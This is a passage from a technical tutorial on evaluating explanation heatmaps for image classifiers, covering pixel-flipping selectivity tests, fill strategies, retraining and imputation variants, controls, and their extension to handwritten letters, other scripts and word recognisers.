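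The same caution applies to software. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* lists a "Continuity Test" among the robustness metrics, next to separate entries for the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity. The label doesn't specify the norm, normalisation or way of combining results. Two checks can help identify these choices for any such metric. Multiplying all relevance by 10 should multiply the tutorial's ratio by 10, while a normalised score won't change. On $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with gradient × input, halving the gap between two points on opposite sides of the border $x_1 = x_2$ should roughly double a ratio but leave a plain distance almost unchanged.

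## How to run the selectivity test by removing pixels

While the continuity test compares the explanations of similar images, the selectivity test checks a single explanation by removing its highest-scored pixels. Montavon and colleagues describe this test, pixel-flipping, as a loop:

1. Record the class score $f(x)$ of the current image.
2. Find the feature with the highest relevance.
3. Remove that feature and return to step 1, until no features are left.
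4. Plot the recorded scores and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

If $f_k$ is the class score after $k$ removals and $n$ is the number of features, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f_{k-1} + f_k}{2}.$$

A low AUC means that the score fell early, so the method ranked the features that matter most to the score near the top. The loop as written never records the score of the completely emptied image, so the code needs to record the score once more after the loop ends. With a fixed fill value, every removal order starts from the same image and ends with the same empty one, so the methods can differ only in the scores recorded in between.

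Samek and colleagues report the average drop after up to $L$ removals, which they call the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} (f_0 - f_k).$$

A higher AOPC is better. If the run removes the whole image and the fill is fixed, AOPC and AUC rank the methods identically on any one image. If the run stops early, the stopping point can change the ranking. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of each photograph, to save computing time.

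The recorded output should be the one that the heatmap explains. Some studies track the classifier's accuracy instead, but Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that this can mislead even for a linear model. For example, removing a pixel that supports "3" and "8" equally lowers both scores by the same amount, so the predicted label doesn't change, even if that pixel contributed the most to the score for "3".

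### The tutorial's patches

On MNIST, Montavon and colleagues removed patches of 4 × 4 pixels by setting them to black. A 28 × 28 image has 49 such patches, so a full run takes 49 removals instead of the 784 needed to remove one pixel at a time. They found deep Taylor LRP more selective than sensitivity analysis and gradient × input, but they limit this finding to "this particular case". The text gives no AUC values, so it is unknown how large the advantage is or how often it would occur on other digits.

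About half of the 49 removals leave the image unchanged. If the digit's 20 × 20 box is exactly centered, it covers the inner 25 patches, and the other 24 are blank margin. Setting a black patch to black doesn't change the score, so every blank patch near the top of a ranking adds a flat step to the curve.

The natural score for a patch is the sum of its pixels' relevances, although positive and negative relevances can cancel, as they do in the quadrant sums. Signs also matter when ranking patches or pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for the image model VMamba, ranks pixels by the absolute value of their relevance. This puts strong evidence against the class early in the removal order, and removing it raises the score. For example, gradient × input gives relevances of 3, 1 and −2 for $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$. Setting the features to zero in signed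 order produces the scores 2, −1, −2, 0 and an area of −2. Ranking by absolute value produces 2, −1, 1, 0 and an area of 1, which is a worse result for the same explanation.

Patch size can also change the ranking of methods. In the published version of their paper, Samek and colleagues repeated their test on photographs using patches from 1 × 1 to 19 × 19 pixels. LRP did best at every size. Deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with patches of 9 × 9 or larger. They attribute this to the network's 11 × 11 pixel filters. Deconvolution heatmaps look much like the filters, and a large patch destroys a filter's whole response while a single pixel barely affects it. On digits, single pixels and 2 × 2 patches are worth trying as well as the tutorial's 4 × 4.

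### Ranking once or after every removal

Read literally, the loop computes a new heatmap after every removal, because step 3 changes $x$ and step 2 finds the highest relevance in the current $x$. But the caption of the tutorial's illustration refers to "the heatmap", as if there were only one, and other papers rank the features once. Samek and colleagues define a heatmap as an ordered list of locations and work through that list. The pixel-flipping code in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) sorts the relevances before its loop begins, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the curve the same way.

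The two readings can favor different methods. For example, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ has a score of 1.4 at $(1, 0.9, 1)$. Suppose the three-unit network computes the maximum and a separate unit handles $x_3$. Gradient × input then gives $(1, 0, 0.4)$, because it assigns all the credit for the maximum to the larger input. Deep Taylor LRP gives $(0.55, 0.45, 0.4)$.

| Method | Removal order | Scores | AUC |
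|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, ranked once | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.4, 1.3, 0.9, 0 | 2.9 |
| Gradient × input, recomputed | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.4, 1.3, 0.4, 0 | 2.4 |
| Deep Taylor LRP, either way | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.4, 1.3, 0.4, 0 | 2.4 |

Once $x_1$ is removed, $x_2$ becomes the maximum, and a new gradient shows this. Recomputing therefore hides the weakness of the original explanation, which assigned no relevance to $x_2$ even though it was almost as large as $x_1$.

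Ranking the patches once, on the original image, is the better default because it tests the explanation that people will look at. Recomputing the ranking after each removal tests how well the method can guide a search through increasingly damaged images. It also takes more compute. At three forward passes per LRP heatmap, a run over 49 patches takes about 148 passes with recomputation and 52 with a single ranking. A paper that recomputes should say so, because its AUCs aren't comparable with those from a single ranking.

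### Black removal on a black background

A linear model with four pixels shows what blackening does to the comparison. Let

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 5x_4 \quad\text{at}\quad x = (1, 1, 1, 0),$$

and remove pixels by setting them to 0. The score is 6, and $x_4$ contributes nothing to it because it is already black. Sensitivity analysis gives 9, 4, 1 and 25, so it removes $x_4$ first. Gradient × input gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it removes $x_4$ last.

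| Method | Removal order | Scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | $x_4, x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 13 |
| Gradient × input | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 7 |

Sensitivity analysis correctly identifies $x_4$ as the pixel the score reacts to most strongly. It does worse on this test because $x_4$ is already black, so removing it first changes nothing. Setting pixels to black on a black background favours methods that multiply by the input, since they automatically rank blank pixels last. Wang and Wang draw a similar conclusion from linear models, where weight × input does best at pixel-flipping because it measures exactly what the test measures.

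Blackening also can't test relevance that a method rightly assigns to blank pixels. Samek and colleagues give the example of a "3", where the horizontal bar is evidence for the digit, but so is the absence of strokes on the left that would turn it into an "8" or a "9". If a heatmap highlights the empty space on the left, the test blackens pixels that are already black and the score doesn't change, so a heatmap that ignored this evidence would get a better AUC.

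Changing the last weight in the example to −5 reproduces the situation by making $x_4$ a blank pixel where ink would count against the class. Gradient × input still gives it 0, but sensitivity analysis ranks it first. Deep Taylor LRP does too, because its rule for pixels between 0 and 1 divides the score in the proportions 3 : 2 : 1 : 5. The table compares blackening with inversion, which replaces each pixel $x_i$ by $1 - x_i$.

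| Method | Scores, blackening | AUC | Scores, inversion | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 6, 3, 1, 0, −5 | 4.5 |
| Sensitivity analysis and deep Taylor LRP | 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 13 | 6, 1, −2, −4, −5 | −4.5 |

Inversion reverses the ranking of the methods. It adds ink at $x_4$, which lowers the score by 5, so the methods that identified the blank pixel as evidence now do best. Sensitivity analysis does well here only by chance, because it ignores signs. With the original weight of +5, it would still invert $x_4$ first and raise the score from 6 to 11, while Deep Taylor LRP would give $x_4$ a relevance of 0 and leave it until last.

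Blackening pixels puts sensitivity analysis at a disadvantage, which may explain part of LRP's lead over it in the tutorial. But if black is stored as 0, blackening favours gradient × input over deep Taylor LRP, which can give relevance to blank pixels. LRP's lead over gradient × input is therefore more convincing than its lead over sensitivity analysis.

Bach and colleagues inverted pixels in their original MNIST experiments, so they could test the evidence from blank pixels. In one experiment, they explained the output for "8" on images of a "3" and inverted the pixels that counted most strongly against "8". After some intermediate numbers of flips, the network classified the image as an "8". The same procedure was less successful at turning a "4" into a "9". It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the output for "9" rose only moderately.

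### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A network needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" one always means replacing it. Wang and Wang point out that no replacement is provably free of information. Samek and colleagues compared four on photographs from the SUN397 collection:

- random colours from a uniform distribution,
- random colours from a distribution fitted to natural images,
- the average colour at that location over all images,
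- a blurred version of the original patch.

They removed patches from most to least relevant according to LRP, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. Blurring hardly worked, since the network could still classify images whose most relevant patches were blurred. Filling patches with the average colour didn't make the score drop abruptly either. Filling them with either kind of random colour removed more information and produced much larger gaps.

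Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise for their main experiments, partly to see how the classifier behaves on images far from its training data. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues instead advise keeping the modified image as close as possible to realistic data so that the network continues to work reliably. Samek, Montavon and Müller co-wrote both papers. Noise destroys the patch's content more thoroughly, but a realistic fill makes the fall in the score easier to interpret.

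The two aims conflict on digits. Black is the most realistic fill, since most of any digit image is black, but it leaves blank pixels unchanged and so can't test them. Uniform noise changes every patch, including those in the margin, but adds grey speckle that real digits don't have. Pasting in pixels from another digit keeps the strokes realistic but may introduce evidence for the wrong class. Inversion changes both ink and blank pixels, but it turns a blank 4 × 4 patch into a solid white square.

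The fill value also has to be on the same scale as the network's input. *How Much Can I Trust You?* draws a uniform random value, subtracts the pixel's mean over the training set and divides by the pixel's standard deviation. If MNIST is standardised this way, filling with 0 sets each pixel to its mean grey level, not to black.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates them from their surroundings and so avoids visible artefacts. It compares integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion on two photo classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input, made the score fall by far the fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The paper connects the early drop with adversarial examples and reports that LRP and occlusion did not encounter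 them. A fast initial drop can therefore mean that a method has found a weak spot of the network instead of the evidence it normally uses. A single AUC would hide this pattern, so the curves belong in the results too.

### The damaged-digit objection

The main objection to pixel-flipping is that a digit with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network handles such images poorly, even if the removed pixels didn't support the class. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) warns that this can make comparisons between attribution methods misleading.

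Removing the left-hand strokes of an "8" should lower the score for "8", because what remains is close to a "3", which is a normal digit. Removing every second patch instead leaves a checkerboard of fragments, which makes a fall in the score hard to interpret.

Wang and Wang found an example of the problem on ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image, and then in random order. In the VGG-16 network, random removal lowered the score and the accuracy faster than removal in Grad-CAM's order. A random order contains no information about the network, so the faster drop must have come from the damage to the images.

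Wang and Wang's explanation is that removing scattered pixels disrupts an image more than cutting a compact hole does. The methods that did best in their comparison were plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation (a related backward-pass method), all of which produce scattered scores. To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, they selected the top $N$ pixels according to Grad-CAM and removed them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a completely random one. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the $N$ pixels were gone, and it disappeared as removal approached all $N$, since both orders had by then removed the same pixels. Both location and scatter seem to matter, although the experiment couldn't vary one while holding everything else fixed.

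On digits, this objection is strongest when single pixels are removed. Sensitivity heatmaps are scattered, so removing one pixel at a time could leave holes all over a digit and give sensitivity analysis an unfair advantage. Removing patches of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the problem because every removal has the same shape. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the removed patches may be scattered under one method and adjacent under another.

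Testing a network on images unlike its training data can distort the results even before any pixels are removed. In Samek and colleagues' comparison, sensitivity analysis did worse than random order only on SUN397. On photographs from MIT Places, the source of the same classifier's training data, it did better than random, at least at first. They attribute the difference to the SUN397 images lying outside the training data, where partial derivatives reflect parts of the function that training did not shape properly. A digit classifier trained on MNIST and tested on handwriting from another source could have the same problem.

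### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-scored pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such damage, a low accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information about the class. Accuracy should fall further with a better attribution method.

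ROAR takes a lot of computation. Wang and Wang note that it needs a new network every time the number of removed pixels changes. Comparing three methods at five removal levels takes 15 networks, or 75 with five training runs for each. Each method must also produce a heatmap for every training image, which means 180,000 heatmaps for MNIST. This is feasible for a small digit network but computationally demanding for a large photo classifier.

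Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the training data, and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation gives all the relevance to the first pixel. If we remove that pixel and retrain, the new network learns to use the second, and the accuracy doesn't change. ROAR would therefore score the explanation poorly, even though it described the original network correctly. Neighbouring pixels in a digit often have nearly the same value.

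The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap covers exactly the ink of a "3" and the fill is grey, the result is a grey "3" on a black background. A new network can easily learn to recognize it, so a method that found every ink pixel would appear to fail. Black fill avoids this leak because it erases the digit, but it brings back the problem with blank pixels.

A variant that takes less computation is to train one network on digits with randomly chosen patches removed, then run ordinary pixel-flipping on it. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) mentions training with removed features as a way to make such images reliable, though it requires a lot of computation. For MNIST it takes only one extra training run, and every attribution method can use the same network. Because the holes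 are random, their shape is unrelated to the class during training. However, the test no longer applies to the original network.

### Filling the gaps with noisy estimates

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong and colleagues observe that existing pixel-removal tests produce conflicting rankings and can require too much computation to be practical. Their test, ROAD, avoids retraining by keeping the original network and replacing the removed pixels with noisy estimates. The estimates keep the image plausible, and the noise makes it harder to recognise which pixels are missing. ROAD adds one imputation per modified image, which takes far less computation than training a network.

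How well this works on digits depends on how much of a stroke the estimate restores. Suppose the fill is the average of the four adjacent pixels, before any noise. In the middle of a stroke three pixels wide, all four neighbours are ink, so the estimate is ink and the removal changes nothing. In a vertical stroke one pixel wide, two neighbours are ink and two are black background, so the pixel drops only to half brightness. A plausible fill can therefore make a good heatmap look unselective. Larger patches reduce this effect, but the centre of the patch has no known neighbours, so the estimate becomes less certain.

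### Separating the ranking from the removal method

Blücher and colleagues kept the original network and evaluated the removal method itself. They tested 40 removal strategies by varying the fill, the number and shape of the image segments, and the classifier. They filled the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, pixels from a random training image, a colour sampled from the image itself, or the output of either a classical inpainting algorithm or a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content.

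They show how badly the rankings can disagree with three methods, integrated gradients, LRP and a gradient-based saliency map:

| Place | Training-image fill, highest first | Training-image fill, lowest first | Diffusion fill, highest first | Diffusion fill, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
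| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Integrated gradients ranks first or last depending on the fill and the removal order, so running only one of these four tests could produce a clear winner that another test would contradict.

To compare removal methods, Blücher and colleagues remove segments in random order and average the probability of the original class over the removal steps. They call this average the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". A low score means that the probability falls quickly even when no heatmap guides the removal. The choice of fill affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

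The effect of a fill can depend heavily on the model, though. Two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture gave very different results with mean-colour patches. One quickly stopped predicting the original class, while the other kept predicting it with high confidence even when much of the image was covered. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the second network's training, which used elaborate image alterations and taught it to ignore uniform patches. How natural a fill looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how a network will respond.

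A high R-OMS score isn't enough reason to choose a fill, because a fill that restored every removed pixel perfectly would get the best possible score but make the selectivity test useless. The score is more helpful for explaining why removal strategies rank attribution methods differently. When Blücher and colleagues sorted the strategies by R-OMS, those with similar scores produced consistent rankings.

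Their remedy is to combine both removal orders in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{lowest first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{highest first}}.$$

A wide gap is good, because the score should stay high when irrelevant features are removed and drop sharply when relevant ones are. Samek and colleagues had used essentially the same quantity to compare their four fills. If a fill causes general damage that lowers both curves equally, the subtraction cancels it. Damage that depends on the pattern of removed pixels doesn't cancel, so scattered heatmaps could still have an advantage. Blücher and colleagues report that SRG gave consistent rankings across all 40 strategies, though it requires a second run per image.

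The earlier function $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ shows why one order isn't enough. With a single ranking and black fill, the two methods get these areas:

| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Deep Taylor LRP | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

LRP does better when the highest-scored features are removed first, and gradient × input does better when the lowest-scored are removed first. Both results reflect something true about the function. Removing $x_2$ is harmless while $x_1$ is present, as gradient × input implies, but $x_2$ matters once $x_1$ is gone. LRP has a slightly better SRG score here, but that single number does not show that the methods have different strengths.

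*MambaLIFT* also uses the difference between the two areas, and adds a safeguard against picking a convenient fill. It fixed its settings and its primary fill, the mean colour, before the evaluation on 1,000 held-out images. Under that fill, the new method beat MambaLRP in both configurations tested. The paper then repeats the evaluation with a blurred fill and the same heatmaps. Fixing the choices in advance takes no extra work and is especially valuable when researchers test their own method. But a fill chosen in advance can still be unsuitable, so the second fill is still necessary.

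### Controls for a digit experiment

Removing patches in random order is the most important control, because it shows how fast the score falls when no attribution method chooses the order. A method that doesn't lower the score faster than random removal has shown no selectivity under the fill used. On digits, random removal should use the same patches and fill as the methods, with the results averaged over at least ten random orders per image.

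Removing the lowest-scored features first is another control. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) replaced pixels of small colour photographs with random colours. The score fell faster when the highest-scored pixels were replaced first than when the order was random or lowest-scored first. The table shows both controls applied to the original four-pixel example, with the weight of +5 and black fill.

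| Order | AUC, highest first | AUC, lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Random, on average | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 13 | 11 | −2 |

Sensitivity analysis does worse than chance, which we couldn't have known from the AUC of 13 alone. In a linear model with a fixed fill, the areas for the highest-first and lowest-first runs always add up to twice the area for random removal, so the lowest-first run provides no new information. In a real network, the areas don't have to add up this way, so the lowest-first run is worth doing.

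The CLEVR-XAI paper recommends a brute-force search for the best removal order as a second reference point, to show how well any ranking could have done. Trying all orders of 49 patches is impossible, but a greedy search can test every remaining patch at each step and remove the one that lowers the score most. This takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 forward passes per digit. The greedy order isn't guaranteed to be the best, and it may exploit the same weak spots as an adversarial example, so it is a benchmark for the AUC, not an explanation of the model.

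Black, inversion and uniform noise are a reasonable set of fills for the removed pixels. Black keeps the images fairly realistic, inversion tests the evidence in blank areas, and noise shows whether the ranking depends on a fixed replacement value. Noise needs several draws per image, and Samek and colleagues repeated theirs ten times. The results for each fill should stay separate, because an average would hide a reversal like the one between blackening and inversion.

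The tutorial's illustration can't show how much the results vary between digits. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each collection, which took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations. MNIST needs much less computation. Testing one removal order on all 10,000 test digits takes 490,000 forward passes through a small network, plus the computation for the heatmaps. The ten digit classes are worth reporting separately, since blank areas may matter more as evidence for a "3" than for a "1".

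Class scores differ in scale from one image to the next, so digits with high scores can dominate an average of raw AUCs. One solution is to rescale each curve to start at 1 and end at 0:

$$\tilde f_k = \frac{f_k - f_n}{f_0 - f_n}.$$

With a fixed fill, $f_0$ and $f_n$ are the same for all methods, so dividing by $f_0 - f_n$ doesn't change their ranking on any single image. Images where $f_0$ barely exceeds $f_n$ need separate treatment, because the division magnifies small changes.

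The spread matters as much as the mean, and the most useful spread is that of the difference between two methods on the same digit. Suppose methods A and B have mean AUCs of 0.30 and 0.33 over 100 digits, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the per-digit differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.005, and A's lead of 0.03 is six times as large, even though the two methods' ranges overlap heavily. A histogram of the differences would also show whether A wins by a little on most digits or by a lot on a few.

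## Both tests on letters, other scripts and words

Both tests are harder on letters than on digits because there are more classes, some letters differ only by a small mark, and a network that reads words outputs a sequence of characters instead of one label. Hardly anyone has run the tests under these conditions. The two studies that come closest, one on words in photographs and one on handwriting, measured selectivity but not continuity.

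### Character datasets and what people have tested on them

*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) extended MNIST to handwritten letters in the same 28 × 28 format, with 62, 47 or 26 classes depending on how each version treats digits and letter case. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduced Kuzushiji-MNIST, which has 70,000 images of ten cursive Japanese characters, and a larger set with 49 classes.

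Ten digits form 45 pairs that a network could confuse, while the classes in the 62-class version of EMNIST form 1,891. A confusion matrix helps to choose which pairs to test. On the 26-class version, a simple network with 85% accuracy most often confused I and L, followed by G and Q. The 26- and 47-class versions put "i" and "I" in one class. A capital "I" has no dot, so a network trained on these versions may rely less on the dot. The 62-class version separates "i" from "I", which makes it better for testing "i" against "l".

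Kuzushiji has the opposite problem, since a single class can contain several very different shapes derived from different Chinese characters. This variety can lower the scale-free continuity ratio suggested earlier, which divides the change in a heatmap after a shift by the typical distance between heatmaps of the same class. If the change is 2 and the typical distance is 4 between examples of one shape but 8 across shapes, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the method is no more stable. The typical distance should therefore be measured between examples of the same shape.

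No published study seems to run either test on EMNIST or Kuzushiji. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) made deep Taylor heatmaps for two similar characters from the 49-class Kuzushiji set, *a* and *me*. But they measured whether people could predict the classifier's answers after seeing the heatmaps, and a heatmap can help with that even if it changes abruptly when the character moves.

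Other character studies compare heatmaps with what people look at or expect. Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*, tracked the eyes of 32 people reading Devanagari and Latin characters. When the network was right, Grad-CAM highlighted regions similar to those the readers looked at, but it typically highlighted different ones when the network was wrong. *Multi-Head Attention based interaction-aware architecture for Bangla Handwritten Character Recognition* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for two predictions and concludes that the network doesn't learn from background noise. Two maps are weak evidence for that. Removing background patches and checking whether the score changes would be a more direct test.

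### Removing the dot from an "i"

Suppose the dot of an "i" measures 3 × 3 pixels and the test removes 4 × 4 patches, as Montavon and colleagues did on digits. The grid of patches can fall on the dot in 16 ways. The dot lies inside one patch in four of them, straddles two patches in eight, and straddles four patches in the other four.

This can change the removal order. Suppose a heatmap gives each dot pixel a relevance of 1 and each pixel of the stem, which is also three pixels wide, a relevance of 0.6. If the dot lies inside one patch, that patch scores 9 and is removed before a patch with four rows of stem, which scores 7.2. If the letter sits one pixel higher and the dot straddles two patches, those patches score 6 and 3, so the full stem patches are removed first. The explanation is equally good in both cases, but the test removes the dot first in only one of them.

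Repeating the test with the grid in all 16 positions and averaging the results reduces this effect. Another solution is to treat the dot and the stem as separate segments, which is easy because they don't touch. Larger patches make the problem worse. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels would probably remove the dot together with part of the stem, so the test couldn't show which one mattered.

The heatmap's resolution also limits these tests. *NObSP* (2026) reports that several class activation methods, which compute a coarse map and enlarge it, scored near zero on a test that changed single pixels of photographs, so the study switched to removing contiguous patches. On an "i", a map whose cells are larger than the dot can't separate the dot from its surroundings, whatever the patch size.

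Arabic would be a good script for this test because removing one dot can turn a letter into another real letter. According to *Leveraging Transfer Learning and Mobile-enabled Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), 16 of the 28 Arabic letters have dots, and some letters differ only in the number or position of their dots. This weakens the objection that the network has never seen images like the damaged ones. The objection is stronger for EMNIST, where removing the dot from an "i" leaves a stem that is shorter than a normal "l" and sits low in the frame.

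The gap between the dot and the stem also distinguishes an "i" from an "l". Testing this evidence requires a fill that adds ink, as it does for the empty space to the left of a "3".

### Why "i" and not "l"?

The stem supports both letters, so a good explanation of the score for "i" may rank it above the dot. To see the consequences, let $s$ and $d$ be 1 while the stem and the dot are present and 0 once they are gone, with these two class scores:

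$$f_i = 6s + 3d, \qquad f_l = 7s - 2d.$$

The intact letter scores 9 for "i" and 5 for "l". Without the dot, it scores 6 and 7, so the network classifies it as an "l".

| Recorded score | Stem removed first | AUC | Dot removed first | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_i$ | 9, 3, 0 | 7.5 | 9, 6, 0 | 10.5 |
| $f_i - f_l$ | 4, 5, 0 | 7 | 4, −1, 0 | 1 |

If the test records $f_i$, a heatmap scores well for ranking the stem first, even though the dot distinguishes "i" from "l". For a pair that differs by one mark, the difference $f_i - f_l$ is the better score, and the heatmap has to explain that same difference. One way to do this is to subtract the output weights and bias for "l" from those for "i", which gives a single output that any of the attribution methods can explain. Deep Taylor LRP should run on this output only while it is positive, because the method's continuity guarantee doesn't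 cover negative outputs.

As in the translation test, the class must stay fixed throughout. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the choice between the predicted and the true class among those that affect removal test results. In the example, a test that followed the network's current prediction would switch to "l" once the dot was removed and record 7 instead of 6. With probabilities, the curve might hardly fall, since the network could give "l" as high a probability as it had given "i".

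### Shifting a single letter

EMNIST letters have less room to move than MNIST digits. Cohen and colleagues enlarged each character to fill most of the frame and added a border of two pixels before the final resizing, whereas MNIST leaves about four. Wide letters such as "m" can therefore barely move sideways without a larger canvas. An "i" or "l" is narrow enough to shift horizontally but has almost no room vertically.

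The distance between images is a particularly poor guide here. If an "i" has the same 3 × 3 dot above a stem 15 pixels tall and three wide, with ink at 1 and background at 0, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 36 pixels, an L2 distance of 6. Erasing the dot changes nine pixels, a distance of only 3. A continuity search over all images within a distance of 3 would include the "i" without its dot, for which the explanation should change. Comparing only pairs with the same prediction and a similar score avoids most such cases.

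Quadrant sums can also miss a shift in relevance between the dot and the stem, because the upper half of the image contains part of the stem. Summing the relevance of each separately, using two masks that move with the letter, is better. If the dot's share of the relevance drops from 40% to 10% when the letter moves by one pixel, while the explained score stays at 4, the explanation has shifted to different evidence.

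There seem to be no published translation curves or continuity scores for letters in any script, so the evidence is still limited to digits, where it goes a little beyond the translation test. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that slight Gaussian noise on MNIST digits considerably changed the explanations from every method tested, while the predicted probability barely changed. Gradient methods might be less stable on an "i" than on a "2", since the few pixels in the dot can decide the class, but this is an open question.

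### STRExp and the reading of words

The largest relevant study is on scene text, meaning words photographed in everyday settings, such as on shop signs. In *Scene Text Recognition Models Explainability Using Local Features*, Ty and Atienza (2023) compared their own attribution method, STRExp, with eleven others on six recognition models and ten test sets. They took the selectivity test directly from the 2017 tutorial but didn't test continuity.

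A word recogniser predicts a character for each position. Attribution methods need a single score, so the usual approach is to average the outputs for the whole word and explain the average. Ty and Atienza call this the global explanation. STRExp adds a local explanation for each character, computed only from the score at that character's position, and averages the local explanations with the global one. It uses the attribution method that had the lowest selectivity AUC when applied globally.

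The researchers removed segments of the image and recorded the model's text accuracy in one version of the test and its mean confidence in the other. They report that STRExp had the lowest AUC in most cases. Six models, ten test sets and two measures make 120 comparisons, but the results appear only as plots, so it is hard to tell how often STRExp had the lowest AUC and by what typical margin.

Part of STRExp's lead comes from its design. It builds on the competitor that scored best on the same measure later used to rank them all, so it would probably have beaten most of the other ten methods even if the local explanations had added nothing. The informative comparison is with the method it was built on. The ten test sets come from only seven collections, three of which appear in two versions, so the evidence is also narrower than it looks. The comparison includes plain gradients and gradient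 × input but not LRP, and it has no random removal order as a control.

If the global score is a plain average of the character scores, averaging local explanations makes no difference for gradient × input, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For methods that square the gradient or take its absolute value, averaging local explanations can recover pixels that affect two characters' scores in opposite directions. Suppose a pixel has a derivative of +2 for one character and −2 for another. The two cancel in the global score, so sensitivity analysis of that score gives the pixel 0, but each local explanation gives it 4.

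Accuracy and confidence can also disagree. Text accuracy normally counts a word as correct only if every character is correct. Suppose a word has three letters with two segments each. When a letter loses one segment, the model's confidence in it falls from 1 to 0.4, but the model still reads it correctly. When the letter loses both, confidence falls to 0. One heatmap ranks the segments so that each letter is removed completely before the next, and the other ranks them so that every letter loses one segment before any letter loses its second.

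| Removal order | Mean confidence | AUC | Word correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by letter | 1, 0.80, 0.67, 0.47, 0.33, 0.13, 0 | 2.9 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| One segment from each first | 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.27, 0.13, 0 | 2.7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3.5 |

The second heatmap scores slightly better on confidence, but the first scores much better on accuracy. A method can get a good accuracy AUC just by finding the letter that is easiest to destroy. Confidence is the better measure for a heatmap of the whole word, as long as it is the confidence in the original characters.

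### Following one character through a sequence

Explaining one character requires a score that keeps referring to that character, and its position in the output does not identify it reliably enough. In "ship", the "i" is the third character. If the test removes the "h", the model may read "sip", where the third character is "p". The score for "i" in third place then collapses, even though the test did not alter the "i".

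Many handwriting recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which creates a similar problem for the translation test. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) explains that CTC divides the image into frames from left to right and predicts the probability of every character, or of a blank symbol, in each frame. If each frame covers four pixels, a shift of four pixels moves the "i" into the next frame. The score for "i" in the old frame falls, and the relevance changes with it. Always choosing the frame with the highest score for "i" would follow the letter, but the gradient would jump whenever a different frame took the highest score. Summing the scores for "i" over a fixed window of frames avoids these jumps, provided the word has no other "i" nearby.

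Another option is to compare two whole words that differ in one character:

$$\log p(\text{ship} \mid x) - \log p(\text{shlp} \mid x).$$

CTC computes the probability of a word by adding up the probabilities of all the frame sequences that produce it, so this score doesn't depend on a particular frame. The score works well for gradient methods, but LRP would need an extra rule to pass it back to the individual frames.

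Moving a single character in a word also changes the spacing around it. If the "i" in "ship" moves to the right, the gap after the "h" widens and the gap before the "p" shrinks until the letters touch. A change in the explanation could come from the new position or from the new spacing. Two runs can separate these effects. In the first, the whole word moves across a wider background, which changes the position but not the spacing. In the second, the "i" stays in place while its neighbours move.

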